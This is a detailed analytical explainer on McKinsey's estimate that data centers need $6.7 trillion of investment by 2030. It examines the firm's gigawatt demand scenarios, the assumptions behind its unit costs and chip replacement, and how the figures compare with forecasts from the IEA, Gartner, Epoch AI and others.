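# McKinsey's estimates of AI data center and compute investment through 2030

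## What McKinsey published and what its figures measure

*The cost of compute*, published in April 2025 by the management consulting firm McKinsey & Company, estimated that the world would have to invest $6.7 trillion in data centers by 2030 to keep up with demand for computing. Its subtitle, "A $7 trillion race to scale data centers", rounds that figure up. The total includes $5.2 trillion for facilities equipped for AI and $1.5 trillion for facilities that handle ordinary computing, such as email, web hosting and file storage. The $5.2 trillion comes from the middle of three scenarios for AI. The low and high scenarios give $3.7 trillion and $7.9 trillion.

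### Authors and readers

McKinsey partners Jesse Noffsinger, Mark Patel and Pankaj Sachdeva wrote the article with three colleagues for *McKinsey Quarterly*, the firm's magazine. They wrote it for executives at property developers, utilities, chipmakers and cloud companies who have to decide how much to invest.

McKinsey sells advice to companies that build, power and finance data centers, so many of these readers are also its customers or potential customers. The article draws partly on "dozens of client interviews", in which chief executives were wary of investing at full pace because they could not predict demand far enough ahead. On an explainer page that repeats the $6.7 trillion figure, McKinsey invites readers to "directly engage with" seven of its partners, including all three lead authors of the article. The same page describes how energy investors, real estate companies and telecom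 operators could profit from the boom.

So McKinsey gains when executives treat data centers as a large and urgent question. That doesn't show the number is too high. A consultant can also earn fees by talking a client out of a bad project, and McKinsey warned in the April article that companies that overinvest risk stranded assets, which stop being useful before they have earned back their cost. But this incentive is a reason to examine how McKinsey reached the number, and it has published only some of its calculations.

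### The publications in order

McKinsey was projecting data center demand before AI dominated the subject. *Investing in the rising data center economy* (Bangalore, Bhan and colleagues, 2023) projected that demand in the United States would grow from 17 gigawatts (GW) in 2022 to 35 GW in 2030. McKinsey sizes data centers by the electrical power they use, measured in gigawatts. The paper was written for prospective investors and mentioned AI mainly as a way to run cooling systems.

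The outlook had changed considerably by September 17, 2024, when McKinsey's "How data centers and the energy sector can sate AI's hunger for power" put US demand at more than 80 GW in 2030 and the required investment in data center infrastructure at more than $500 billion. "AI power: Expanding data center capacity to meet growing demand", published on October 29, 2024, covered capacity more broadly. The explainer, which lists that article among its references, gives a midrange scenario in which worldwide demand for AI-ready capacity grows by 33 percent a year between 2023 and 2030.

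McKinsey then published the cost estimate on April 28, 2025, according to its *Data center demands*, a chart page drawn from the article. On August 8, 2025, the firm reused the total in *The data center balance*, a piece for US state governments, and added that more than 40 percent of the money would go to the United States. McKinsey's *Scaling bigger, faster, cheaper data centers with smarter designs* also appears to date from 2025, since it gives a figure for spending "over the course of 2025". It covers construction, and its total of more than $1.7 trillion by 2030 excludes computing hardware. On December 17, 2025, McKinsey published *The next big shifts in AI workloads and hyperscaler strategies*, which divides AI capacity by type of workload.

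Two McKinsey articles from 2026 update the series but do not replace its dollar total. *Powering AI* considers whether the United States is building too many data centers and too much power generation for them, and McKinsey's answer to both questions is "probably 'No.'" The American Public Power Association, a trade group for community-owned utilities, dates the article July 31. The following month, Panas and Coggins (2026) called the findings "reassuring" in *Emerging ideas for leaders*, a newsletter for executives. The other article, *Colos*, is about colocation providers in the Asia–Pacific region, companies that build data centers and rent space and power in them to others. It cites a report from March 2026, so it was published that month or later. McKinsey's research indicates that these providers could build more than 70 percent of the capacity serving the region's demand by 2030.

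McKinsey's projections of US data center demand in 2030 rose steeply across these articles, from 35 GW in January 2023 to more than 80 GW in September 2024, 90 GW or more in December 2025 and 121 GW in July 2026. The first and last figures are comparable because both count only the power that goes to computing equipment, and the last is about three and a half times the first. The $6.7 trillion estimate dates from the middle of this period. If McKinsey repeated that calculation with its 2026 projection of US demand and changed nothing else, the total would be higher.

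### Units and terms

McKinsey measures data centers in gigawatts because, as Bangalore and colleagues explained, power reflects the number of servers a center can house much better than floor area does once some racks draw many times more electricity than others. McKinsey notes that a center of 30 megawatts (0.03 GW) counted as large ten years ago, while a campus of 200 megawatts is now normal. The $5.2 trillion estimate assumes 125 GW of AI capacity, which would fill more than 600 such campuses.

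This figure is a *capacity*, the power that data centers can supply to equipment at any one moment. Analysts of the electricity system usually give the *energy* that data centers use over a year in terawatt-hours (TWh). A year has 8,760 hours, so one gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 TWh. Real facilities use less than their capacity would allow. In the design article, McKinsey expects worldwide capacity demand of about 220 GW in 2030, which would use about 1,930 TWh at full capacity all year. It expects actual consumption of 1,400 TWh, or 73 percent of that. For the United States, McKinsey's *AI's power binge* projects 606 TWh in 2030, which is 86 percent of what 80 GW would use at full capacity all year. No fixed factor converts McKinsey's gigawatts into its terawatt-hours, and the firm adds to the confusion by using the phrase "power demand" for both.

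*IT load* is the power that reaches a data center's servers, storage and network equipment. The rest goes to cooling and other overhead. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is total power divided by IT load, so a facility with no overhead would have a PUE of 1. McKinsey puts current industry averages at 1.5 to 1.7 and the target for modern designs as low as 1.1. A gigawatt of IT load might therefore need 1.1 GW from the grid in one data center and 1.7 GW in another.

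In the overbuilding article, McKinsey expects about 84 GW of new IT load in the United States by 2030, which it equates to about 120 GW of new total power demand. It also expects the IT load of US data centers to reach 121 GW that year. The last two figures are close by coincidence, since the 120 GW covers only new demand, including overhead, while the 121 GW is the IT load of all US data centers, old and new.

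That example also depends on the distinction between total capacity and incremental capacity, which is the capacity companies add during a period. McKinsey projected worldwide demand for 156 GW of AI capacity in 2030, of which 125 GW would be new. Its chart shows yearly additions rising from 13 GW in 2025 to 31 GW in 2030, for a total of 124 GW (the 1 GW difference is due to rounding). McKinsey's own description of the chart, which accompanies the design article, mistakenly gives 124 GW as the amount added "per year".

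McKinsey's figures measure *capital expenditure*, or capex, which is money that companies spend on long-lived assets such as land, buildings, chips and power plants. They exclude running costs such as electricity bills and salaries. AI chips are an awkward fit for this category because they age so fast. McKinsey assumes that owners replace their AI accelerators (chips specialized for AI computing, such as GPUs) every four years and counts the replacements as capex, according to its technical note, which is reproduced in *Projected 5 Year AI CapEx Spend Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025), a chart from the Japanese banking group MUFG. McKinsey leaves out software and IT services on the grounds that they need relatively little capital.

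AI computing consists of *training*, which builds a model, and *inference*, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Training needs very dense clusters of chips that work in step, but no user is waiting for the result, so a company can put the cluster somewhere remote where power is plentiful. Inference has to respond quickly, so it tends to run closer to cities. In its December 2025 article, McKinsey put training at 23 GW and inference at 21 GW in 2025, and projected that training would reach 62 GW and inference 93 GW by 2030.

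Most of this capacity will serve *hyperscalers*, the companies that run very large cloud data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. McKinsey expects them to take about 70 percent of US capacity, both owned and leased. A hyperscaler that leases often rents from a colocation provider, and the two companies then each pay for part of the data center. Bangalore and colleagues explain that the provider supplies the space, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own computers.

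### Required investment and predicted spending

The $6.7 trillion is McKinsey's estimate of what all companies together would have to spend for data center supply to match demand. McKinsey projects how much capacity customers will want and calculates what it costs to build, power and equip each added gigawatt. In April 2025 it wrote that data centers "are projected to require" this amount. The estimate is not a forecast of actual spending, and McKinsey doubted at the time that companies would spend that much, reporting in the same article that "current investment levels lag demand".

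Actual spending could fall short of the requirement or exceed it. Companies might want more data centers than utilities can connect, leaving money unspent even though the demand is real. They might also build for customers who never come, and so spend more than necessary.

The model's name supports the same reading. McKinsey's source note, as reproduced by MUFG, lists a "Data Center Capex TAM model". TAM stands for total addressable market, meaning all the sales that suppliers of a product could compete for. Such a figure helps a maker of transformers or cooling equipment judge the size of the opportunity, but it is less useful for estimating what Microsoft will spend in 2027.

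McKinsey also did not calculate its total by adding up announced projects, and its later work gives a good reason to avoid that method. Developers often ask several utilities for a grid connection at once and build wherever they get power first. In the 2026 overbuilding article, McKinsey found that requests for large connections in the United States were nine times the new demand it projected for 2030. When the utility American Electric Power Ohio introduced a special tariff for large customers, its list of requests shrank from 30 GW to 5.64 GW.

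The $6.7 trillion also covers six calendar years, since the yearly additions run from 2025 through 2030. An even split would come to about $1.1 trillion a year. McKinsey's *The data center dividend* puts the annual investment at roughly 1 percent of world GDP. Hyperscalers expected to spend $300 billion in 2025, according to McKinsey. The gap between that figure and the yearly average does not show that the world was far behind, because only about a tenth of the new AI capacity was due that year, and the $6.7 trillion includes power plants and other companies' data centers, which are not in hyperscalers' budgets.

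McKinsey has since restated its original requirement as a forecast of what companies will spend. In its August 2025 article for US states, McKinsey wrote that "companies will invest almost $7 trillion", and *Data centers*, its article on energy, says "we predict that global spending on data centers could reach $7 trillion by 2030". The April wording fits the calculation better, because multiplying projected demand by unit costs gives the investment needed to meet that demand but doesn't show whether companies can raise the money or will choose to.

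## How McKinsey projects demand in gigawatts

### The 2024 range and the 2025 scenarios

The $6.7 trillion estimate rests on a demand projection that McKinsey published earlier, in October 2024. *AI power* put worldwide demand for data center capacity at 60 GW and projected that it would grow 19 to 22 percent a year, reaching 171 to 219 GW in 2030. In a less likely case, demand would grow 27 percent a year and reach 298 GW. The range was wide because McKinsey could not tell how fast companies would adopt AI, which chips they would use, how much power those chips would draw, or how much of the work would run outside large data centers.

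In April 2025, McKinsey charted a single path for demand, from 82 GW in 2025 to 219 GW in 2030. AI demand rises from 44 to 156 GW, and all other demand from 38 to 64 GW. This base scenario matches the top of the main range McKinsey gave six months earlier, in 2024. McKinsey probably changed how it presented the same three scenarios rather than raising its forecast.

To see this, start with the AI capacity that already existed. The 44 GW for 2025 includes 13 GW added that year, so 31 GW stood at the end of 2024, and adding 125 GW gives the 156 GW projected for 2030. (This also confirms that the 125 GW covers six calendar years, although McKinsey speaks of "the next five years".) The high and low scenarios add 205 and 78 GW of AI capacity. If non-AI demand is 64 GW in all three, the totals for 2030 come out within 2 GW of the figures from October:

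| April 2025 scenario | AI capacity added (GW) | Implied AI total in 2030 (GW) | Implied overall total (GW) | October 2024 figure (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 78 | 109 | 173 | 171 |
| Base | 125 | 156 | 220 | 219 |
| Accelerated | 205 | 236 | 300 | 298 |

So the gigawatt figures in the cost estimate very likely date from 2024. Using the midpoint of the main 2024 range, 195 GW, as the base scenario would have meant adding about 100 GW of AI capacity instead of 125 GW. McKinsey kept the same projection for at least another eight months. In December 2025, its *The future AI workload* still showed demand rising from 82.3 GW to 219.0 GW.

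### How the model adds up demand

The fullest public description of a McKinsey computing model is in Annex B of the Compute Evidence Annex, published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025). The department commissioned McKinsey to project the UK's supply of and demand for computing to 2035. The model projects UK demand of 6.3 GW in 2030. It draws on McKinsey's global data center model, though the worldwide calculation may differ in its details.

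McKinsey estimated each kind of demand separately up to 2030 and then added them together:

1. For inference by businesses, it estimated how much value AI could create in each industry, how quickly companies would adopt it and how much computing their uses would need. This gave a forecast of spending on generative AI. McKinsey converted the spending into gigawatts using an estimate of running costs per watt.
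2. For inference by consumers, it forecast how many times a day a person with an internet connection would use a language model, and multiplied this by the computing needed per interaction, which it took from past trends.
3. For training, it started from the known costs of developers such as OpenAI and estimated those of similar companies by comparison. It extended the historical growth in these costs and again converted money into gigawatts at a running cost per watt.
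4. For other accelerated computing, it took worldwide demand for AI-ready servers, based on forecasts of Nvidia chip shipments, and counted whatever generative AI did not account for.
5. For traditional computing, it used worldwide shipments of CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers.

McKinsey treated public services much like businesses, and mostly extrapolated after 2030.

The projected gigawatts depend heavily on the conversion from money to power. A chart in the annex puts the cost of running a data center in London at about £9.50 per watt. At that rate, £9.5 billion of annual spending becomes 1 GW of demand, and doubling the running cost would halve the gigawatts. Because the conversion starts from spending, a new chip that answers twice as many questions per watt doesn't change the projected gigawatts unless McKinsey also lowers its spending forecast. In the consumer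 calculation, efficiency gains lower demand directly because they reduce the computing needed per interaction, which is one of the inputs.

McKinsey's use of chip shipments could also make its estimate of total AI demand depend on the forecast of server sales. Other accelerated computing is a remainder, so a lower forecast for generative AI could simply make the remainder larger and leave the total unchanged. The sources for McKinsey's worldwide chart also include Nvidia's presentations to investors and reports from the market research firms Gartner and IDC. Chip sales measure what data center owners buy, which can exceed what their customers turn out to need.

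Some inputs are more speculative. DSIT's notes repeatedly cite "Situational Awareness", a 2024 essay series in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted very rapid progress toward AI that surpasses people. It is one source for the growth of British AI demand and for an estimate that computing per token (a short piece of text) could grow by up to 1.3 times a year. The notes list it together with Nvidia's specification sheets and data from the research group Epoch AI, so it is hard to tell how much it influenced the result.

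### Whether efficiency will reduce demand

McKinsey's main assumption is that people will use any savings from efficiency to run more AI. In April 2025, it gave the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had reported that its V3 model cost about 18 times less to train and 36 times less to run than OpenAI's GPT-4o. From a preliminary analysis, McKinsey concluded that more experimentation and training across the industry would probably offset such gains, so long-term demand for computing would change little.

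That assumption is demanding. McKinsey expects the power used for inference to grow about 4.5-fold between 2025 and 2030. If the power needed per answer fell 36-fold, people would have to request about 160 times as many answers to produce that growth. Fewer would be enough if the answers were harder, and McKinsey notes that inference on OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost six times as much as on GPT-4o. Still, the reply about experimentation and training covers only part of the projection, because inference accounts for about two thirds of the growth in AI capacity after 2025.

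The evidence since then mostly supports McKinsey. According to the International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, the power used per AI task is falling at a rate without precedent in the history of energy. Yet data centers used 17 percent more electricity in 2025, and use by those focused on AI grew faster. The agency attributes this to a growing number of users and to energy-intensive uses such as AI agents. Gartner (2026) estimates that servers built for AI used 95 TWh in 2025, 84 percent more than the year before, and expects 175 TWh in 2026. DSIT reports that the performance of machine learning chips has improved by 31 percent a year, but that the cost of training AI models has still grown 2.6-fold a year since 2016.

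In its December 2025 article on workloads, McKinsey projected that inference would grow by 35 percent a year, but added that better hardware, smaller models and more efficient number formats could reduce growth to between 4 and 7 percent. Inference would then need 25 to 29 GW in 2030 instead of 93 GW, and total demand would be 151 to 155 GW, well below the lowest of McKinsey's three scenarios. McKinsey attributes this possible slowdown partly to slow permits and limited grids, which would hold back supply rather than demand. Even so, its published scenarios do not cover an outcome that it considers possible.

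DSIT is more cautious than McKinsey was in April. It writes that an advance beyond DeepSeek could let the UK meet its demand with less computing, or could raise demand by making AI more useful. The growth of 2025 and 2026 shows that AI use can grow faster than efficiency, even when efficiency improves very quickly, while AI is still spreading. That growth is weaker evidence about 2030, when many of the people and companies that want AI will already have it.

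### The projections for the United States

The September 2024 projection of more than 80 GW for the United States started from 25 GW that year, according to McKinsey's *How data centers and the energy sector can sate AI's hunger*. McKinsey expected data centers' electricity use to rise from 178 TWh to 606 TWh in 2030, or 11.7 percent of all US power demand. This was toward the high end of forecasts at the time. Among the 2030 forecasts collected in POWER's *The Big Picture*, Rystad Energy expected 307 TWh, Goldman Sachs 455 TWh, and the US Department of Energy 675 TWh.

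The 121 GW that McKinsey projected in July 2026 counts only IT load. In 2024 McKinsey described its 80 GW projection only as "demand" and "capacity", so the two figures may not measure the same thing. If the 80 GW included cooling and other overhead, data centers would have to average 86 percent of full power to use the forecast 606 TWh of electricity. If it was IT load, adding overhead at the 2026 article's ratio (120 GW of total power for 84 GW of IT load) would bring the total to about 114 GW, and data centers would have to average only 61 percent. The second reading is more plausible, because Gartner's figures for capacity and electricity use imply that data centers average about half of full power.

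On that reading, the two figures are comparable, and McKinsey raised its projection by about half in less than two years. If the 80 GW included overhead, only about 56 GW of it would have been IT load, and the increase was larger.

Other forecasters also raised their estimates. S&P Global (2026) reports that its 451 Research unit now expects US data centers to need 183 GW from the grid in 2030, up from 117 GW in its June 2025 forecast. That figure includes cooling, lighting and cryptocurrency mining. Adding overhead raises McKinsey's 121 GW to about 173 GW, which is close to the 451 Research forecast. The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for utilities, now expects data centers to use 9 to 17 percent of US electricity by 2030, according to Energy Central. That range is 60 percent higher than the one it gave in 2024.

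### Why McKinsey expects a power shortage

Requests to connect large new users to the US grid suggest far more growth than any of these forecasts. They total nine times McKinsey's projection of new demand, or roughly 1,100 GW if the comparison is with its 120 GW of total power. McKinsey expects that most of this will never be built. Some developers apply in several places at once, and some have no tenant and want a connection so they can sell the project to a company able to build it. Requests also outpace the supply of chips. But contracted projects and those likely to go ahead within 12 months still total twice McKinsey's projection.

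McKinsey nevertheless thinks the country is more likely to have too little power than too much. It estimates that existing power plants have about 40 GW to spare and that companies have committed to build another 100 GW. Retiring coal and gas plants will remove 50 to 75 GW. That leaves 65 to 90 GW to meet about 120 GW of new demand, a shortfall of 30 to 55 GW by 2030. McKinsey also considers power plants a safer investment than the fiber-optic cables that telecom companies overbuilt around 2000, because factories and other customers could use the electricity if data centers did not.

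The shortfall would disappear if new demand came in 25 to 46 percent below the projection, depending on how many old plants close. McKinsey calls the path to 2030 "relatively certain" because of announced projects, secured grid connections and the published spending plans of hyperscalers. These are good evidence of what companies intend to build, but much weaker evidence that customers will pay to use it. Whether companies are building too many data centers depends on those customers. McKinsey addresses that question with other signs, such as contracts for future capacity and the strong cash flow of hyperscalers. It also reports that 71 percent of organizations have had negative outcomes when introducing AI, and that parts of the industry look like a bubble.

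A power shortage could also keep companies from building enough data centers to meet demand. If the United States runs 30 to 55 GW short, companies may be unable to run all of the 121 GW by 2030 unless they generate more of their own electricity. Nearly 60 percent of the power industry leaders McKinsey surveyed in 2025 expected permanent on-site generation by then.

### Comparison with forecasts of electricity use

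McKinsey's 219 GW is in line with some other estimates of worldwide capacity. JLL, a property services company, says in its *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* that capacity could reach 200 GW by 2030, and Gartner expects power demand of 290 GW. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, forecasts electricity use instead. Its latest projection, in the November 2026 World Energy Outlook, is about 1,000 TWh by 2030, according to Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) says this is the Stated Policies Scenario, which is based on the direction of existing government policies.

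Data centers drawing 219 GW all year would use about 1,920 TWh, nearly twice the IEA's figure. Much of the difference comes from utilization, the average share of full power that data centers use. McKinsey's electricity forecast implies 73 percent utilization, which removes more than half of the gap. Gartner's figures for 2025, 104 GW and 447 TWh, imply only 49 percent. At that rate, McKinsey's 219 GW would use about 940 TWh, slightly less than the IEA expects.

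Differences in definition have the opposite effect. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* counts cooling, backup power and lighting as well as computing equipment. DSIT measures McKinsey's British projections in IT load, and if the worldwide figure is also IT load, it excludes the electricity used for cooling. Comparing growth rates avoids most of these problems, as long as each forecaster uses the same definition throughout. The IEA's 2025 figure comes from *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

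| Forecaster | Measure | 2025 | 2030 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | Capacity demand (GW) | 82 | 219 | 2.7-fold |
| Gartner | Power demand (GW) | 104 | 290 | 2.8-fold |
| Gartner | Electricity use (TWh) | 447 | over 1,200 | 2.7-fold |
| IEA | Electricity use (TWh) | 485 | about 1,000 | 2.1-fold |

If electricity use grew from the IEA's 2025 level as fast as McKinsey expects capacity to grow, it would reach about 1,290 TWh in 2030. A gap of nearly 30 percent between the two projections therefore remains after allowing for units and definitions, probably because McKinsey projects customer demand while the IEA projects the electricity data centers will actually use. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) kept the agency's outlook close to that of 2025 because of shortages in energy and technology supply chains, including gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and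 memory chips.

McKinsey's newer US projection of 121 GW widens the disagreement. If data centers use as much electricity per gigawatt of capacity as in McKinsey's 2024 article, 121 GW would use about 920 TWh a year, almost as much as the IEA expects for the whole world. The projection also fits poorly with McKinsey's worldwide total of 219 GW. It would leave only 98 GW for all other countries, compared with about 129 GW under McKinsey's December 2025 projection of 90 GW for the US. Unless McKinsey now expects much less growth elsewhere, the worldwide total is out of date.

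## How gigawatts are turned into dollars

### The three components

For each AI scenario, McKinsey estimated the cost of data center facilities, of the IT equipment inside them, and of the power plants and transmission lines that supply them. The chart that MUFG reproduces gives these amounts for 2025 through 2030, in trillions of dollars:

| Scenario | AI capacity added (GW) | Facilities | IT equipment | Power | Total |
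|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 78 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| Base | 125 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Accelerated | 205 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 0.6 | 7.9 |

(The constrained components add up to 3.8 because of rounding.)

The note under the chart gives only a few of the assumptions. IT equipment means servers, storage and networks, including new AI accelerators every four years. Power costs $2.2 billion to $3.2 billion per GW, depending on the region and whether the electricity comes from gas, gas with storage, or solar. Besides software, McKinsey leaves out local distribution lines because it expects most AI data centers to exceed 50 megawatts and connect directly to the transmission grid. The note does not give the price of a server or a building, although facilities and IT equipment make up 94 percent of the base total.

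Dividing each amount by the capacity added gives a rough idea of those prices. McKinsey did not publish these unit costs, which are in billions of dollars per added GW:

| Scenario | Facilities | IT equipment | Power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 12.8 | 33 | 2.6 | 47 |
| Base | 12.8 | 26 | 2.4 | 42 |
| Accelerated | 12.7 | 23 | 2.9 | 39 |

Facilities cost almost the same per gigawatt in all three scenarios, so McKinsey probably multiplied the added capacity by a single price. The cost of power per gigawatt stays within the published range, but IT equipment costs much less per gigawatt in the scenarios where companies add more capacity.

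### Replacing old chips

Chip replacement would produce this pattern, because companies have to replace the chips in their existing data centers no matter how much new capacity they build. If that cost is about the same in every scenario, it adds more to the cost per new gigawatt when fewer gigawatts are added. A fixed cost of $1.25 trillion plus $16.7 billion for each added gigawatt reproduces all three of McKinsey's IT totals after rounding.

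The fixed cost of $1.25 trillion is also about the right size to cover replacing old chips. At $16.7 billion per GW, it would re-equip 75 GW. About 31 GW of AI capacity existed at the end of 2024. If chips last four years and the ages of the existing ones were evenly spread, companies would replace all of them by 2028 and half of them again by 2030, which comes to about 46 GW. They would also replace the roughly 28 GW of chips installed in 2025 and 2026, for a total of about 74 GW.

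This close match is partly luck. AI capacity was growing quickly before 2025, so fewer than half of the old chips would need a second replacement. McKinsey's note mentions replacing only accelerators, which should cost less than replacing all the equipment. Three rounded totals also can't rule out other explanations, such as an assumption that prices fall when companies buy more. Replacement is still the most likely cause, since McKinsey says it included replacement spending.

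The figures for non-AI computing support the same conclusion. McKinsey assigns $1.1 trillion to hardware for this work, although capacity for it grows by only 26 GW between 2025 and 2030. That is about $42 billion of hardware per added gigawatt, more than in any of the AI scenarios. Much of this money presumably goes toward replacing servers in existing data centers.

### How long chips last

The same method gives a rough estimate of how much the four-year assumption matters. The table below assumes that annual additions grow steadily from 13 GW in 2025 to 31 GW in 2030, and that re-equipping a gigawatt always costs $16.7 billion.

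| Chip life | Capacity re-equipped by 2030 (GW) | Cost of replacement ($ trillion) | Base scenario total ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 109 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| 4 years | 75 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| 5 years | 50 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| 6 years | 31 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

A one-year change in chip life therefore changes the total by roughly half a trillion dollars. In the Goldman Sachs analysis *Tracking Trillions*, Lee and Greenbaum (2026) likewise find that chip life can shift total investment by hundreds of billions of dollars, and they call it the most influential assumption. But their table keeps chip purchases fixed and varies how quickly owners write off the chips, so it measures the effect on companies' accounts rather than on their spending.

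Chip life matters just as much to the cost of a single data center. Epoch AI estimates that a typical US data center with 1 GW of IT equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year, including running costs and the yearly share of the original investment. The annual cost rises to about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

There is evidence for both shorter and longer chip lives. Nvidia now releases a new chip design every year, and Lee and Greenbaum note that large performance gains push owners to replace hardware early. But older chips can still do less demanding work, and rental prices for Nvidia's A100 and H100 suggest useful lives of five to six years or more. Those prices may be high only because computing capacity is scarce. If so, more chips would become uneconomic once supply caught up.

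According to ITPro's *Analysts ponder whether big tech is 'overbuilding' as AI infrastructure projects accelerate*, McKinsey expects companies to shift after 2030 from building new data centers to putting more efficient chips in existing ones. If chips last four years, the 156 GW of AI capacity projected for 2030 would need about 39 GW of replacement chips a year. That is more than the 31 GW of new capacity McKinsey expects companies to add in 2030, so companies would still spend heavily even if they stopped building data centers.

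### Comparison with current costs

The average of $42 billion per gigawatt in McKinsey's base scenario looks close to recent estimates for new AI data centers. Most of these estimates are for the United States, but they can reasonably be compared with McKinsey's worldwide average because the Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that IT equipment makes up most of the capital cost and sells for similar prices everywhere.

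Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) estimates $8.2 billion for a 200-megawatt campus, or $41 billion per gigawatt. The $8.2 billion includes $5.6 billion for IT, based on the assumption, stated in the paper's March 2026 draft, that AI training equipment costs about $40 million per megawatt and uses 70 percent of the campus's capacity.

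Lee and Greenbaum assume $80,500 for each 3,000-watt chip, including its share of the server, or about $27 billion per gigawatt. They add $15 billion per gigawatt for the facility and $2.5 billion for power. The brokerage Bernstein has a lower estimate of $35 billion per gigawatt, according to the Investing.com article *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). It estimates that each rack of Nvidia chips costs $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for infrastructure.

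In billions of dollars per gigawatt, the estimates compare as follows:

| Estimate | Facilities | IT equipment | Power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, base scenario | 13 | 26 | 2 | 42 |
| McKinsey, without replacements (inferred) | 13 | 17 | 2 | 32 |
| Epoch AI | 14 | 30 | not included | 44 |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | 11 | 28 | 2 | 41 |
| Lee and Greenbaum | 15 | 27 | 2.5 | 44 |
| Bernstein | 15 | 20 | not included | 35 |

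The second row is the better comparison, because the other estimates cover equipping a data center once, while McKinsey's average also includes replacing chips in other data centers. If the inference about replacement is right, McKinsey assumed a new gigawatt would cost about $32 billion, roughly a quarter less than Epoch AI or Lee and Greenbaum estimate. At $44 billion each, 125 new gigawatts would cost $5.5 trillion, excluding chip replacement. Re-equipping another 75 GW at $27 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt would add more than $2 trillion.

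That conclusion depends on what McKinsey means by a gigawatt. The comparison above treats the 125 GW as IT load. If the 125 GW includes cooling and other overhead, Epoch AI's figure falls to about $30 billion per gigawatt, because fewer servers fit within each gigawatt, and McKinsey's implied price looks about right. Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion, however, is already the cost per gigawatt with overhead included. Only 167 of the campus's 200 megawatts reach the IT equipment, so the cost per gigawatt of IT load is about $49 billion.

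Facilities have probably become more expensive too. Lee and Greenbaum write that older cloud data centers cost about $10 million per megawatt, while the newest AI data centers increasingly cost $15 million to $20 million because they have higher power density and need more elaborate cooling. McKinsey's estimate implies $12.8 million per megawatt, which is between the two. At the newer prices, facilities for 125 GW would cost $1.9 trillion to $2.5 trillion instead of $1.6 trillion.

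Nvidia gives much higher figures. In 2025 it estimated $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, and The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, now expects $60 billion to $80 billion. Nvidia profits when customers plan for large hardware budgets, but it also knows its future prices better than outside analysts do. Bernstein thinks the 2025 figure probably referred to later generations of chips. Those chips will fill most of the capacity in McKinsey's projection, since more than half of the additions come after 2027.

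### Who receives the money

McKinsey also divides the $5.2 trillion by type of investor. It assigns $0.8 trillion to "builders", such as property developers and construction companies, and $1.3 trillion to "energizers", which include utilities, telecom operators and makers of cooling and electrical equipment. The other $3.1 trillion goes to "technology developers and designers", which make chips and computing hardware. McKinsey does not count operators, such as hyperscalers and colocation providers, or AI architects, which develop AI models.

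These amounts do not match the three components in the chart. For example, energizers receive $1.3 trillion, while the power component is only $0.3 trillion. Power and cooling equipment inside AI data centers, such as transformers, backup generators and chillers, explains most of the difference. *Beyond compute*, a later McKinsey article (Zegeye, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025), estimates that $720 billion of the $5.2 trillion will pay for this equipment. It would fall under facilities in the chart, but its makers are energizers.

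Networking probably explains much of the rest. The chart includes it in IT equipment, whereas McKinsey's article lists fiber and cable under energizers and does not mention networking under technology developers. Moving $0.2 trillion of networking makes the two divisions nearly agree:

| Item | Amount ($ trillion) | Component in the chart | Type of investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and storage | 3.1 | IT equipment | Technology developers |
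| Networking | 0.2 | IT equipment | Energizers |
| Power and cooling equipment on site | 0.7 | Facilities | Energizers |
| Land, buildings and other construction | 0.9 | Facilities | Builders |
| Power plants and transmission | 0.3 | Power | Energizers |

This gives $1.2 trillion for energizers and $0.9 trillion for builders, each within $0.1 trillion of McKinsey's figure. The differences could come from rounding or from the fiber connections that Zegeye and colleagues include in non-IT costs.

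The word "investor" is misleading for chipmakers, because most of the $3.1 trillion that McKinsey assigns to technology developers is revenue for companies like Nvidia. The figure closely matches the chart's IT component, which is hardware that data center owners buy. McKinsey writes that technology developers have the greatest investment needs, "more than $3 trillion over the next five years", and recommends that they expand their factories. Chipmakers do need to invest in factories, but they recover that cost through chip prices, so adding it to the total would count the same money twice.

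A similar mistake would be to add the data center budget of an operator such as Microsoft or Amazon to McKinsey's $5.2 trillion total. This would count much of the budget twice, because hyperscalers will pay for a large part of the buildings and chips in that total. McKinsey marks operators' capital expenditure as "not included in this analysis", but it appears to leave out only their other investments, such as data center software, automation and the design of their own chips.

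McKinsey states that, because of these omissions, its analysis "likely undercounts the total capital investment needed". It does not estimate by how much, since the missing investment overlaps with companies' research budgets. The omissions matter less than chip prices and chip life for estimating the cost of the data centers themselves, because software and research are mostly separate expenses.

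### Why McKinsey has also published smaller totals

In October 2024, *AI power* put the investment needed to expand data center infrastructure at "more than a trillion dollars". McKinsey gave no breakdown or end date. The figure probably excluded computing hardware, so it is probably not comparable to the $5.2 trillion estimate that followed six months later.

McKinsey's 2024 estimate for the United States supports this. Voronoi's *Data Centers Are Devouring U.S. Power* (2025), a chart based on that estimate, gives $500 billion for more than 50 GW of new capacity, or about $10 billion per gigawatt. That could pay for buildings and their electrical systems but is far too little to also fill them with AI chips. At the same price, the 111 to 159 GW of worldwide growth that McKinsey projected in October 2024 would cost $1.1 trillion to $1.6 trillion.

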